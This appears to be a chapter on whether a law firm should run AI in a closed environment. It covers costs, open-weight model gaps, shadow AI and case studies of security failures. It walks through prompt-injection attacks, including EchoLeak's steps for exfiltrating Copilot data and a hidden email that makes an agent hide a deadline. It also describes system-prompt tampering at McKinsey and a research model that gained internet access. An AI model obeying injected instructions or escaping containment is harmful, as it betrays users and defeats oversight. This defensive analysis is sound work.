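A bank can therefore use a cloud-hosted model under the UK rules if it manages the provider properly. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* advises firms to be able to show who is responsible for each AI system. The bank should also know where its data goes, secure the right to audit the provider, and rehearse losing the service. If its compliance staff insist on on-premises AI, the bank should ask which rule requires it, because the requirement may come from the bank's own policy.

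## What does a closed environment cost?

The drawbacks of a closed environment depend mostly on who runs the model. A private connection to a cloud-hosted model gives lawyers much the same model that other firms rent. If the firm runs the model itself, it usually has to accept a less capable one, pay for machines that sit idle at night, and do security work that a provider would spread over thousands of customers. Its lawyers may also dislike this model and quietly use something else.

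### How far open-weight models trail

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary ones on a broad index of ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's gap from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a firm whose clients object to Chinese models.

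Other measurements mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own broad index for January to May 2026. Its summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives longer lags for particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

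| Source | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

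The choice of test explains some of the difference. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose to report suggested only two. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests can understate the lag because developers can tune a model to them and because the questions can end up in training data. A firm should therefore treat three months as the optimistic end of the range.

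The gap also tends to be larger on practical work than on exam questions. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite working programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Which firms would notice

A firm that writes complicated software or hunts for security flaws would notice the gap quickly, but the law firm's property lawyers might not. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the gap mattered mostly for software tasks that would take a skilled person eight to twelve hours. Both kinds of model could do shorter jobs, and neither could reliably do longer ones. Newer models have since raised those limits, but checking a lease and drafting a reply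 is well below both.

Mozilla does report a clear lead for proprietary models in professional knowledge work, where Claude Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points above the open-weight Kimi K3. A lead of that size means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons, so Kimi K3 would still win more than a third of them.

The difference is much larger with very long documents. When testers hid several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. This matters to a litigation team that wants to give a model thousands of disclosed pages at once. The property lawyers' assistant is less affected because its search software first picks out a few relevant documents.

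The firm's hardware may limit performance more than its choice of an open-weight model. In September 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the proprietary leader on the index Mozilla used. The best model that fitted on one server was ten points behind the leader, and the best for a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, was 23 points behind. A firm that buys one small machine will not get the performance reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

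Some of the strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are available only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. Even Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its models, released Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its API. The law firm could still reach some proprietary models through a private cloud connection, or buy Google's Gemini for an isolated network, but it could not download GPT-5.5.

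### The break-even calculation

AI services charge by the token, and a thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words. Let Q be the number of tokens the firm uses each month, in millions. If the service charges p dollars per million, the monthly bill is pQ. A firm that runs its own model pays a fixed monthly cost F for machines and staff, plus a running cost v per million tokens, mainly electricity. The two bills are equal when

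pQ = F + vQ, so Q = F / (p − v)

Self-hosting is cheaper above that level of use. If v is at least as high as p, it never becomes cheaper.

Suppose a law firm has 300 lawyers who each make ten requests a day, 20 days a month. That is 60,000 requests a month. If the average request has 9,000 input tokens, from letters and leases, and 1,000 output tokens, the firm uses 600 million tokens a month, 90% of them input.

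DeepSeek V4 Pro's service price was $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, according to CAISI's May 2026 figures. With the firm's mix of input and output, that averages $1.91 per million tokens, compared with $1.13 for GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI rated as similarly capable. DeepSeek raised its output prices in August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. If the largest rise applied to V4 Pro and input prices stayed the same, the average would be $3.17. A premium model might cost the firm $10 per million tokens.

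The firm's own costs are harder to estimate. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) priced the chips for a very large open-weight model at $240,000, or $5,000 a month over four years. If one engineer adds $10,000 a month, F is $15,000. Assume also that electricity costs $0.10 per million tokens and that the server could process 10 billion tokens a month running continuously at full capacity. These assumptions give a sense of scale, but the firm should replace them with real quotes.

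| Service the firm would otherwise rent | Price per million tokens | Break-even use per month | Multiple of the firm's use | Share of the server's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $1.13 | 14.6 billion | 24 | 146% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May price | $1.91 | 8.3 billion | 14 | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, largest August rise | $3.17 | 4.9 billion | 8 | 49% |
| Premium model (assumed price) | $10.00 | 1.5 billion | 2.5 | 15% |

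The law firm does not break even in any of these cases. Its 600 million tokens would use only 6% of the server's capacity and cost $25.10 per million. At 80% of capacity, the same server would cost $1.98 per million, which is close to DeepSeek's May price.

A law firm would struggle to keep a server busy 80% of the time, because its lawyers work at the same time of day. Office hours make up only about 22% of a month, so a server that was busy throughout them would still be idle most of the time. A provider can use those idle hours to serve customers in other time zones. The firm could run overnight jobs, such as checking every old lease for a break clause, but it would need a great many of them.

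If heavier use of agents made the model read and write ten times as much per request, the firm would use 6 billion tokens a month. At that volume, a closed environment would cost less than the $3.17 price if much of the work could run at night.

The firm can still afford to self-host. The total is about $15,060 a month, or $50 per lawyer, which a lawyer who bills $300 an hour earns in ten minutes. If a weaker model requires each lawyer to spend ten more minutes a month on corrections, the cost of the system doubles, so the quality of the drafts matters more to this firm than the price of the tokens.

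### Why a published study is more optimistic

Pan and colleagues compared nine open-weight models with five commercial ones and found that buying hardware to run the open-weight models often pays off. Small models on a $2,000 graphics card broke even in 0.3 to 3 months. Medium models took 2.3 to 34 months and large ones took 4.3 to 69.3 months, depending on which commercial service they replaced.

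Their method divides the price of the chips by the monthly saving, which is the service bill for the same number of tokens minus the cost of electricity. It leaves out staff and maintenance costs, which they list as future work. It also assumes the machine runs at full capacity throughout an eight-hour working day.

That last assumption matters most for small firms. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but their quick payback estimates are based on about 100 million or more. They calculate that one of these models, EXAONE 4.0 32B, pays for itself in 2.26 months compared with GPT-5 at 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the same formula gives about 29 months.

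The study's formula also assumes that the model writes twice as many tokens as it reads. GPT-5's output tokens cost eight times as much as its input tokens, so this assumption makes the commercial service look expensive. The law firm's assistant reads nine times as much as it writes. With that mix, the payback period for the large model Qwen3-235B against GPT-5 rises from 34 months to about ten years. The real period would be shorter because a machine can read faster than it writes, but the study still doesn't support buying servers to save money on work like the law firm's.

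The prices in the study are now over a year old, and whether a firm saves money by buying a server for four years depends on how rental prices change over that time. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest service with roughly GPT-4's ability fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August, but the long-term trend has favoured renting.

### Security work the firm takes on

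One engineer can't provide security cover around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so that takes at least five people once holidays are included. If the firm hired five people only for the AI system, F would rise from $15,000 to $55,000 a month, or about $183 per lawyer. Most firms would share this work with the staff who look after their other systems, but those staff would still need to learn how the model server works.

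The staff would also have to patch quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before they release the update, which gives attackers time to do the same. The popular inference servers are also open-source, so the firm cannot assume that its own server would be safe from such attacks.

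The law firm also loses the provider's abuse monitoring. A provider that has seen a thief misuse one customer's account can look for the same pattern in others, while the firm sees only its own logs. The firm also has to write its own alerts, decide what counts as suspicious and have somebody available to respond at any hour.

Refusals built into the model are a poor substitute because, as CAISI warns, people who host an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, including the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. An intruder who took over the law firm's server could do this and then use the firm's machines to help attack others.

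Mozilla's survey, run with the research company SlashData, suggests this work deters firms. Among 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge of using open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance and updates. Only 17% complained the models were not good enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The survey covered open models generally, including rented ones, so a firm that runs its own servers may find these problems worse.

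### What outsiders no longer test

Providers of popular models benefit when many people try to break those models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The agents worked in 41 simulated situations, and an attack usually had to cause harm and hide itself from the user.

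Such an attack could easily happen at a law firm. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The organisers gave each participating lab the successful attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, so that it could train against them. The law firm benefits somewhat if it adopts a later version of an open-weight model. But nobody in the contest tested the firm's own search software, permissions or system prompt. Only testers the firm hires will test those, and they cannot match the effort of 464 people competing for money.

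Secrecy gives the firm a small advantage in return. Contest participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, while a stranger emailing the law firm would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how often single-turn attacks succeed, not as an estimate of the real-world rate.

Public weights weaken that advantage. An attacker who learns which open-weight model the firm uses can download it and practise attacking it for weeks without a provider noticing. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed ones. Researchers need such examples, but attackers can also read them.

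### How easily open-weight models are hijacked

Open-weight models have generally been easier to hijack than the best American proprietary models, though the gap may be narrowing. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A difference that large is hard to attribute to framing, although the announcement came with a statement from the US commerce secretary about the dangers of foreign AI.

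The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was more encouraging. CAISI put known attacks into emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 for each case, and none hijacked the model. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the proprietary US ones. Because this second test covered just one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack, CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

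A proprietary model is not automatically safer. In the public contest, the most and least robust models were both proprietary. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude and a 59% chance against Gemini. Both models have since been superseded, but the difference is large enough that a firm should ask for hijacking results before choosing any model.

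CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that succeeded against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attack developed against a leading commercial model could therefore also work on the law firm's open-weight model.

If the firm chooses a less robust model, it has to rely more on the restrictions around the model, and those will not stop a hijacked assistant from hiding a deadline from a lawyer.

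### Whether closed tools push staff towards shadow AI

Shadow AI is when staff use AI tools that their employer has not approved. It can defeat the purpose of a closed environment. A lawyer who pastes a memo into a personal chatbot account, for example, sends it to an outside chatbot provider, even though the firm paid for a closed environment to prevent that.

Surveys suggest that the practice is common:

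| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK survey by Censuswide, October 2025 | Microsoft | 2,003 employees | 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work; 51% did so every week |
| Survey in the US, UK and Germany, 2024 | Software AG | 6,000 knowledge workers | Half used AI tools their employer had not provided; 46% would continue despite a ban |
| Survey in 47 countries, 2025 | KPMG, with the University of Melbourne | About 48,000 people | Nearly half of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies |

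Microsoft and Software AG sell software to businesses, and KPMG sells advice, so all three sponsors gain if employers worry about this. The surveys also count harmless uses, such as asking a chatbot for a better word in a birthday message, which may break the rules but doesn't harm a client. The figures are at least a year old, and many employers have since bought approved tools.

It is less clear that poor internal tools cause employees to use unapproved ones. In Microsoft's survey, 28% of those using unapproved tools said their employer offered no approved one, while 41% said they were used to the tools from their private lives. Providing any approved tool deals with the first reason, but the second will remain unless that tool is about as good as the one they use at home.

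*The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT, describes a case that fits this explanation. A corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool, but the lawyer kept drafting with ChatGPT because the firm's tool produced rigid summaries and ChatGPT let the lawyer refine an answer. The Pentagon official who worked much faster at home with a personal Claude subscription had a similar complaint.

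These are anecdotes, and no published study appears to have given comparable teams internal tools of different quality and counted how often each team used outside ones. But the law firm's security rules ban web search in sessions with client files, favour a fixed menu of jobs and cap requests at 30 an hour. Each rule has a good reason, but it also gives a busy lawyer an incentive to open a personal account. If one lawyer in ten used such an account for a single document each week, 30 documents a week would leave the firm with no log and no contract to protect them.

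Blocking chatbot websites on the firm's laptops would stop some of this, but lawyers could still use their phones. The firm should also find out why lawyers use outside tools, preferably through an anonymous survey so that they answer honestly. If they want help with legal research, the firm could give them a separate business account with no access to client files, which would carry little risk. Complaints that the assistant is slow or writes badly should go to the security staff as well as the developers, since they may be the only warning that lawyers are turning to outside tools.

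### Cheaper open models and mixed arrangements

Supporters of open models reply that these costs are falling and that firms don't have to use one arrangement for everything. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, describes a financial technology company that spent 60% of its annual AI budget in three months, mostly because its engineers used the most expensive models by default. It moved most engineering work to open models, kept proprietary ones for hard problems and cut its token costs by 30%. Morgan runs Ollama and drew the example from its own clients, so it probably isn't typical, but the reasoning is sound.

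Many firms now work this way. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, while 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of traffic through one service, Vercel's AI Gateway, grew from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Gillin quotes Dhruv Amin, whose company makes an app-building tool, comparing using a top model for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street". DevRev, which sells business software, told Gillin that open and closed models were almost equally accurate on its own benchmark of business tasks.

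Much of this evidence concerns open models that firms rent. Renting a cheap open model saves money but doesn't create a closed environment, because another company still receives the text. It also lowers p in the break-even formula, which makes self-hosting harder to justify on cost. Better small models help a firm that wants its own machine by lowering the hardware part of F, but they do little to reduce the engineer's salary, which is already two-thirds of the law firm's fixed cost.

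A mixed arrangement makes more sense for the law firm if the firm sorts work by confidentiality as well as difficulty. It could send ordinary leases to a rented model under zero data retention and keep takeovers and similar matters on its own server. For legal research that involves no client papers, it could use the strongest model available, with web search switched on.

The server would still cost about $15,000 a month. If it handled only 5% of the work, or 30 million tokens, the firm would pay $500 per million. The other 95% would cost roughly $1,100 at DeepSeek's May price. The firm would be paying to keep a few matters confidential, and a partner who handles takeovers may well think $50 per lawyer is reasonable. The other lawyers would get better drafts and have less reason to use their own accounts.

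The firm would then have two systems to secure, and someone could send a takeover memo to the wrong one. Lawyers in a hurry should not have to choose between them for every request, and a model should not choose for them. Ordinary code can read a confidentiality label that a partner sets when the matter opens, and send anything without a label to the firm's own server.

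## How do closed environments fail?

The best-documented failures of closed AI environments come from large organisations. Researchers found serious flaws in McKinsey's internal assistant and in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but nobody is known to have used either flaw to harm anyone. In October 2026, however, thieves used one of Binance's internal AI tools when they stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange.

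### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched Lilli, an AI platform for its staff of more than 43,000, in 2023. They use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and chat with a model, sending over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, the start-up CodeWall targeted Lilli with an AI agent. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had only a domain name, with no password or inside knowledge.

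The agent first found Lilli's API documentation, which McKinsey had left open to the public. It listed more than 200 endpoints, addresses where the platform accepted requests from other software. Most required a login, but 22 did not. One of these 22 recorded users' searches in a database. The programmers had handled the search text safely, but the software pasted the labels for each request's contents straight into the SQL command, which left the database open to SQL injection.

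The agent worked this out from error messages that repeated its labels. It tried 15 variations, learning a little more about the command each time, until the database returned live data. Within two hours it could read and change the whole production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agent had used $20 in tokens.

| What the agent could reach, according to CodeWall | Number |
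|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored without encryption | 46.5 million |
| Document passages prepared for retrieval | 3.68 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| AI assistants that staff had set up | 384,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Sets of model settings, including system prompts | 95 |

These are counts of what the agent could access. CodeWall says it looked at only what it needed to confirm the flaws, and it does not claim to have copied the collection. By combining the database flaw with another, the agent could also read individual employees' search histories, from which an outsider could learn which companies a consultant was looking into.

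More worryingly, the agent could write to the database as well as read it. Lilli's system prompts were stored there, so an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command. Consultants would probably have kept trusting the answers because they came from the firm's own tool. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have altered financial advice or instructed the model to slip confidential information into documents meant for clients. CodeWall did none of this, and there is no public evidence that anyone else did.

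CodeWall also argues that a changed prompt leaves no trail in the logs, but many databases can record every change if the owner sets them up to do so. The law firm is still at risk. Two people approve each change to its system prompt on a settings page, and an intruder who writes directly to the database bypasses that page. The assistant's software should therefore compare the prompt's hash with the approved one before each use, just as the firm's servers already check the hash of the weights when they load them. The firm should keep the approved hash somewhere the database account cannot change.

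McKinsey acknowledged CodeWall's report on 2 March and closed the open endpoints the same day. It told The Stack that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

The two accounts are compatible because an agent can count 46.5 million messages without opening them, and McKinsey's statement covers only client information, not staff details or McKinsey's own research. The statement is also only as reliable as the logs it is based on. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw in that time.

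CodeWall has an interest in making the story dramatic because it sells automated security testing. Its article ends by inviting readers to try the product, and it stresses that a widely used free scanner missed the flaw. But Price said McKinsey's staff read and amended the article before agreeing a publication date, so the basic facts are probably right. McKinsey's statement does not confirm the individual figures.

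Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that this was not fundamentally an AI vulnerability, because missing logins and SQL injection are classic failures. Rai is right about the method of entry, but the possible consequences were worse than usual because this system, unlike an ordinary document store, contained instructions that shape the advice 43,000 people receive.

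Lilli also relied on outside AI companies, even though it was an internal platform. McKinsey's then technology chief told The Stack in 2025 that it used OpenAI models to process the firm's documents and a tool from Cohere, another AI company, to rank search results. CodeWall counted 1.1 million files passing through outside AI services. McKinsey had restricted who was supposed to use Lilli, but the platform still sent data to suppliers and its API accepted requests from the internet.

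The law firm can check its own assistant for the simpler of these mistakes with a short program that calls every endpoint without a password and reports any that accepts the request. Staff should run it after every release, because a programmer who adds an endpoint in a hurry can easily forget to require a login.

### EchoLeak and later Copilot flaws

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and company files, and only logged-in employees can use it. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security worked out how an outsider with no account could make it disclose those files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which had to get past several defences:

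1. The attacker sends an email that reads like an ordinary business request to a colleague. Microsoft had a classifier to catch instructions aimed at Copilot, but it did not recognise this one.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a project. Copilot's search picks up the hostile email along with genuine company documents, and the model receives them together.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter was supposed to remove outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
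4. The employee's screen tries to load the image automatically. This sends the address, including the confidential details, to the server named in it.
5. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved servers. The attacker gets around the rule by sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service, which was on the approved list and would fetch pages from elsewhere.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

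Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to open the email or follow a link. But the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, so an attacker could not be sure when the attack would work or what it would yield. Copilot could read only what that employee could read, but if the employee were a law firm partner with access to 400 matters, the attack could expose information from any of them.

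Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, but the only known use is Aim's demonstration.

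Large providers have an advantage in repairs. Microsoft fixed Copilot for every customer at once, while a firm that builds its own assistant has to find and fix such a flaw itself. But Microsoft's customers were exposed for about four months after the flaw was discovered, and they had no practical way of knowing.

The last three steps relied on mistakes in ordinary software, such as an incomplete link filter, which programmers can find and correct. The second step relied on prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent completely, so more attacks of this kind were likely.

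In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw called Reprompt. A single click on a link could make the consumer version of Copilot send a user's data to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect the business version.

In February, Microsoft acknowledged a bug that affected business customers. Copilot had been summarising some emails that customers had labelled confidential, even though they had set it to exclude them. No attacker was involved, and Microsoft said users saw only what they already had permission to see. Even so, for some weeks a firm would have been wrong to rely on those labels to keep takeover emails away from the model. Somebody has to retest such labels after each update.

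EchoLeak's final steps would fail against the law firm's assistant, which shows drafts as plain text and so loads no images. The firm should still recheck its short list of approved outside addresses, because an approved address is unsafe if the service behind it forwards requests elsewhere, as the Teams service did.

### The Binance theft

Binance published its findings on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. Muncaster (2026) quotes from them at length in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

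The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement. The engineer, whom Binance calls Engineer A, installed a fake copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But by then the attackers had learned what Engineer A's job was and who the engineer's colleagues were.

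In September they contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment site, posing as a project director with a job to offer. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that the company they claimed to represent did not exist and that the interviews included a video call with its supposed chief executive. They then asked Engineer B to download a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

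On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a colleague, Engineer C. On Engineer A's computer they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, packaged programs ready to run on a server. On 29 October they logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent the attackers 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency.

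The attackers sent their requests to the service that signs withdrawals, and it signed them, so it was a confused deputy even without a language model. The attackers apparently did not need to steal the secret keys that control the wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence of a key leak.

The AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, but neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how. It might have run commands on colleagues' machines, revealed a password or passed on a malicious file, and each would need a different fix. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, which is more than the sequence of events supports. They reached the wallets nine days later, with stolen credentials and a script.

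The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, as saying of the rest of the attack, "None of it required a model." Segal lists a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in concern about fake interviews, but the list is consistent with Binance's own account.

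Attackers who control one engineer's computer have other ways to reach colleagues, so the theft might well have happened without the AI tool. The deployment token mattered more, because it let the attackers use one engineer's credentials, without anyone else's approval, to put new software where it could request withdrawals.

Binance was also slow to cut off the attackers' access. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that almost $400 million left in the first transactions, which alerted the company. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed while it investigated. Staff lost time because they had to work out procedures for revoking access during the attack. Binance and other platforms eventually froze about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion taken.

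The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, and North Korea denies it. Binance reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year, which is a good record, but the thieves needed only one attack to succeed.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that on 28 November Binance's co-CEO, Yi He, said the company would tighten staff permissions, some of which it had loosened during the year's push to adopt AI. This does not establish that the loosened permissions helped the thieves. But any firm that introduces an AI tool will be tempted to loosen permissions, because the tool becomes more useful as it gains access to more systems.

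Restricting Binance's AI tool more tightly to employees would have made little difference, because the attackers were using an employee's computer. A firm should therefore ask what an attacker could do with each internal tool from a hijacked laptop. At the law firm, an attacker using a lawyer's computer could search that lawyer's matters, but the assistant has no tool for running programs on other people's machines.

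The laptop of the engineer who updates the assistant is more dangerous, because the engineer may hold a token that allows anyone who has it to replace the code that checks everyone's permissions. The firm already requires two administrators to replace the weights. It should also require two to replace the application's code, and it should keep the token off the laptop.

Segal suggests two inexpensive precautions for the earlier stages. Staff should run a stranger's code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Employers should also promise not to punish anyone who reports running malware while applying for another job. Without that promise, an engineer who suspects they ran malware has to choose between keeping quiet and admitting to a job hunt.

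### What still crosses an air gap

A firm could disconnect its AI system from all networks. This air gap stops an attacker abroad from logging in and stolen data from leaving over a network, but people still have to bring documents in and take results out.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reached computers without an internet connection at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, most likely on USB drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings, and the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The attackers wanted to cause damage, so they didn't need to get any data out of the plant. An air gap likewise does little to protect the law firm from a false letter in a client's file or a backdoored model that gives bad advice.

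Stealing data from an isolated network usually requires someone to carry a drive in and back out. In *Jumping the air gap* (2021), the security company ESET examined 17 sets of malware built to attack such networks and found that all of them used USB drives. In a typical attack, the malware infects a drive on an ordinary office computer. When somebody plugs that drive into an isolated machine, the malware copies documents onto it, then sends them out once the drive is back in an office computer.

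A full 64-gigabyte drive carried out of the building each day moves as much data as a continuous connection of nearly 6 megabits per second. If the law firm limited its server's connection to one megabit per second to slow down a thief, someone could still take nearly six times as much data as that connection allows by carrying out one such drive a day.

The firm can prevent this by keeping every drive that enters the environment there until staff destroy it. Summaries come out on separate media, as plain text, after software has checked them. A firm with a larger budget could use a data diode, hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction.

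A drive free of malware can still carry hostile text. If staff bring the landlord's email across the air gap, hidden instructions in it can lead the AI to include the client's highest acceptable rent in a draft reply, which a lawyer then takes back across the gap and sends. The gap adds a delay, but the lawyer could have checked the draft without it.

Updates are difficult to manage because the firm needs them and outsiders write them. A poisoned package like the one in the LiteLLM attack could not send passwords out of an isolated network, but it could delete or corrupt files. Careful checks reduce this danger but delay updates. If staff spend three weeks checking each release, the inference server will always lack the latest three weeks of security fixes. This delay is reasonable while only trusted staff can reach the server, but not if malware or a disloyal employee is already inside the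 network.

The AI system itself may also get out through a gap its designers overlooked. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian guidance for organisations that test AI's hacking abilities, warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards for containment, and recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. It does not cover systems in production, but the law firm should still test its shutdown procedures, given how much time Binance lost.

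### Insiders

An air gap does not stop people who have permission to be inside it. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst with a valid login, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. The networks had no connection to the public internet, but Manning described bringing in rewritable discs labelled as music and using a disc drive to fill them with files.

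Thirteen years later, Jack Teixeira, who did computer support for the US Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had noticed suspicious behaviour beforehand and that some had failed to report it properly. A supervisor who acted on those signs might have prevented the leak, but better isolation would not have.

An AI assistant can help a disloyal employee find confidential information faster. Someone who wanted to know which clients were planning takeovers would once have had to guess which folders to open, but can now ask a badly restricted assistant. The law firm's existing limits on access and requests reduce this danger, but they will not stop a lawyer from photographing a screen or remembering a number.

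Most insiders who break an air gap probably mean no harm. One employee might plug a phone into an isolated computer to charge it. Another might connect the computer to the office network to set up a printer, then forget to unplug the cable. The firm can remove or lock unused ports, and should regularly check that the machines it believes are isolated have no connection.

### How fast hidden signals can carry data

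Malware can also send data out of an isolated computer without a cable or a drive by making the machine give off signals that a nearby device picks up. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many ways to do this, including with heat, fan noise, the flicker of a hard drive's light and faint radio waves from a computer's memory.

The time a leak takes is the size of the data in bits divided by the speed of the signal in bits per second. A two-page memo of 6,000 characters is about 48,000 bits. A 140-gigabyte model is 1.12 trillion bits. The table compares the top speeds the researchers reported with the speed of an ordinary USB drive, which copies 100 megabytes a second.

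| Route | Speed | Time for the memo | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | 250 days | 16 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 53 hours | 142,000 years |
| Radio waves from memory | 1,000 bits a second | 48 seconds | 35 years |
| Hard drive light | 4,000 bits a second | 12 seconds | 9 years |
| USB drive | 800 million bits a second | Under a second | 23 minutes |

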